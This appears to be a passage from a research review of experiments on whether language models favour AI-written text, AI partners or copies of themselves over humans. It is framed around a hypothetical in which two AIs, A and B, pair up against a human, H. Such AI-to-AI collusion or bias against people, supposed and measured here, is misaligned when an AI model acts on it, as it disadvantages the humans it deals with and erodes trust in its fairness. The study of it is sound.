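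In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objects that the models weren't told who wrote each text, so their preference may not come from recognizing an AI author. If the human texts were worse, the models would have had a good reason to prefer the AI texts. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reply to Yu et al* that experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts. Human judges also clearly preferred the human product descriptions, which suggests that those texts weren't bad. But Yu is right that preferring a style is different from favoring its author.

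A later analysis supports this distinction. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-examined 21,828 of the original choices to test whether each model favoured its own writing more than the other models' choices would predict. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could easily be chance. The data would almost certainly have revealed a preference of 5 points. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time. In an older set of results, where models chose between passages for answering a question, the paper did find a preference of about 15 points for a model's own text. However, a passage that a model has written also repeats what the model already believes, so this may be agreement instead of favouritism.

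This preference would hurt a person who wrote to an AI without help, but that person could avoid the harm by having a language model write the message. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing so a "gate tax" on people who want equal treatment. If B judged offers partly by their style, H could have its offer rewritten and lose little. Rewriting would not help H if B cared about who was making the offer.

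### Telling a model who its partner is

In several experiments, the model is told who or what its partner is. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, used a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is closest to two thirds of the average. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is 33. If the others all reason this way and pick 33, the best choice is 22, and so on down to 0. Kim tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 50 times against each of three types of opponent, described as humans, other AIs, and AIs "like you", for a total of 4,200 trials.

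In 21 of the 28 models, guesses were clearly lower against AIs than against humans. Those 21 had a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against AIs, whether or not the AIs were like themselves. Their mean guess was 5.4 against other AIs and 3.7 against AIs like themselves. Kim takes this as a sign of self-awareness and of a belief that AIs are more rational than people. A simpler explanation for the guess against humans is that it's sensible, since people guess around 37 on average in their first round, which makes about 25 the best reply. The guess of 0 against AIs was less sensible, because some older models in the test picked 22, 33 or 50 whoever they were playing.

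The results support part of Yudkowsky's argument, because the models expected other AIs to reason as they do. But a model that expects another AI to be rational may not be willing to cooperate with it. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects a perfectly rational opponent may expect to be betrayed.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, measured favouritism more directly. They put 64 agents into two meaningless groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients, choosing from 13 possible divisions. When both groups were AI agents, the agents favoured their own group under three rates for trading one recipient's points against the other's. When the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared.

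If language models naturally sided with AIs against people, we would expect the opposite result. Wang and colleagues think training gives the agents a bias towards their own group, but also a norm of treating humans fairly that applies only when they believe they are dealing with a human. The bias can return when they are unsure. That could be a practical problem for H, because an AI often can't tell whether a person sent the message it receives. The agents also had no use for the points, so they could treat humans fairly without giving up anything they wanted.

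Telling a model that it faces a copy of itself has less predictable effects. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game. Each model received 10 points per round and could put some into a shared pot, which grew by 60 percent before the two split it equally. A model got back only 0.8 of each point it contributed, so each did best individually by keeping everything, but both did better if both contributed than if neither did. The researchers told each model that it faced either "another AI agent" or itself. The second statement was false in these two-player games, which paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 with Qwen3.

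GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less per round when it was told it was playing against itself and both models were instructed to serve the common good. When both were instructed to be selfish, it contributed about 3 points more. Both differences shrank to less than half a point after the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating who the opponent was. In a third set of games, each model played with three real copies of itself. Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told this and instructed to serve the common good, but GPT-4o's behaviour did not change significantly. Many other comparisons were also not significant. The results show no consistent loyalty to copies, and the experiment can't show whether these models would prefer a copy to a person because it included no human partners.

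Training can change whether a model favors people or AIs. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a game in which one player sends money to another, who may or may not return a fair share. After ten fair exchanges, models trained to be antisocial sent $7.3 to an ordinary person but only $3.7 to someone who used an AI assistant. Models trained to be prosocial sent about $8.6 to both. But when the partner had a record of exploiting others, an antisocial version of the model OLMo sent $3.5 to a device and $1.5 to a person. The direction of the bias depended on the model and on the partner's record.

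Language models may also cooperate out of habit, without calculating what they gain by it. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), they cooperate at high rates in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, almost regardless of how long the game is likely to last or how much they gain by cooperating. Most of the arguments about A and B assume agents that do calculate their advantage. The habit is good for the models' partners, but it might not survive if further training made AIs more responsive to incentives.

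### People bargaining with partners labelled as AI

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports the experiment that looks most like the three-party case. The researchers put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points, over ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but the researchers labelled some as AI and others as human. Each player saw the others' labels but not their own.

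In mixed groups, players labelled as AI were part of the final agreement in 83.5 percent of rounds, and players labelled as human in 88.2 percent. Those labelled as AI also earned about 18 percent less, £0.73 per round against £0.88. Worse terms in agreements that included them accounted for 71 percent of this gap, and being left out for the other 29 percent. They got less even when all three players signed. H could similarly be a full party to its agreement with A and B and still get poor terms.

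The label also matters if H sends an AI to negotiate on H's behalf. The researchers told some groups that the AI players acted independently and others that they acted for a human. The human label was worth £0.160 more per round in the first case and £0.148 in the second, so having a person behind the AI hardly helped, though a modest benefit is still possible. A human who uses an AI delegate to deal with other humans might therefore negotiate faster but earn less.

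Players who preferred human partners were most likely to get one when the preference was mutual. When players with the human label faced one opponent of each kind, 62.9 percent of their two-player deals were with the other "human". For players with the AI label, 52.8 percent were with the "human", close to an even split. These players also made better opening offers to the "human", but the "human" was choosing between two "AIs" and had no reason to favour either.

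A and B could benefit from a mutual preference in the same way. Suppose each of three parties picks one of the others, and a pair forms when two pick each other. If nobody has a preference, A and B make up a third of the pairs that form. If the two AIs mildly prefer each other, each picking the other 60 percent of the time, while H picks either equally often, their share rises to 47 percent. The share of pairs that include H falls from 67 to 53 percent.
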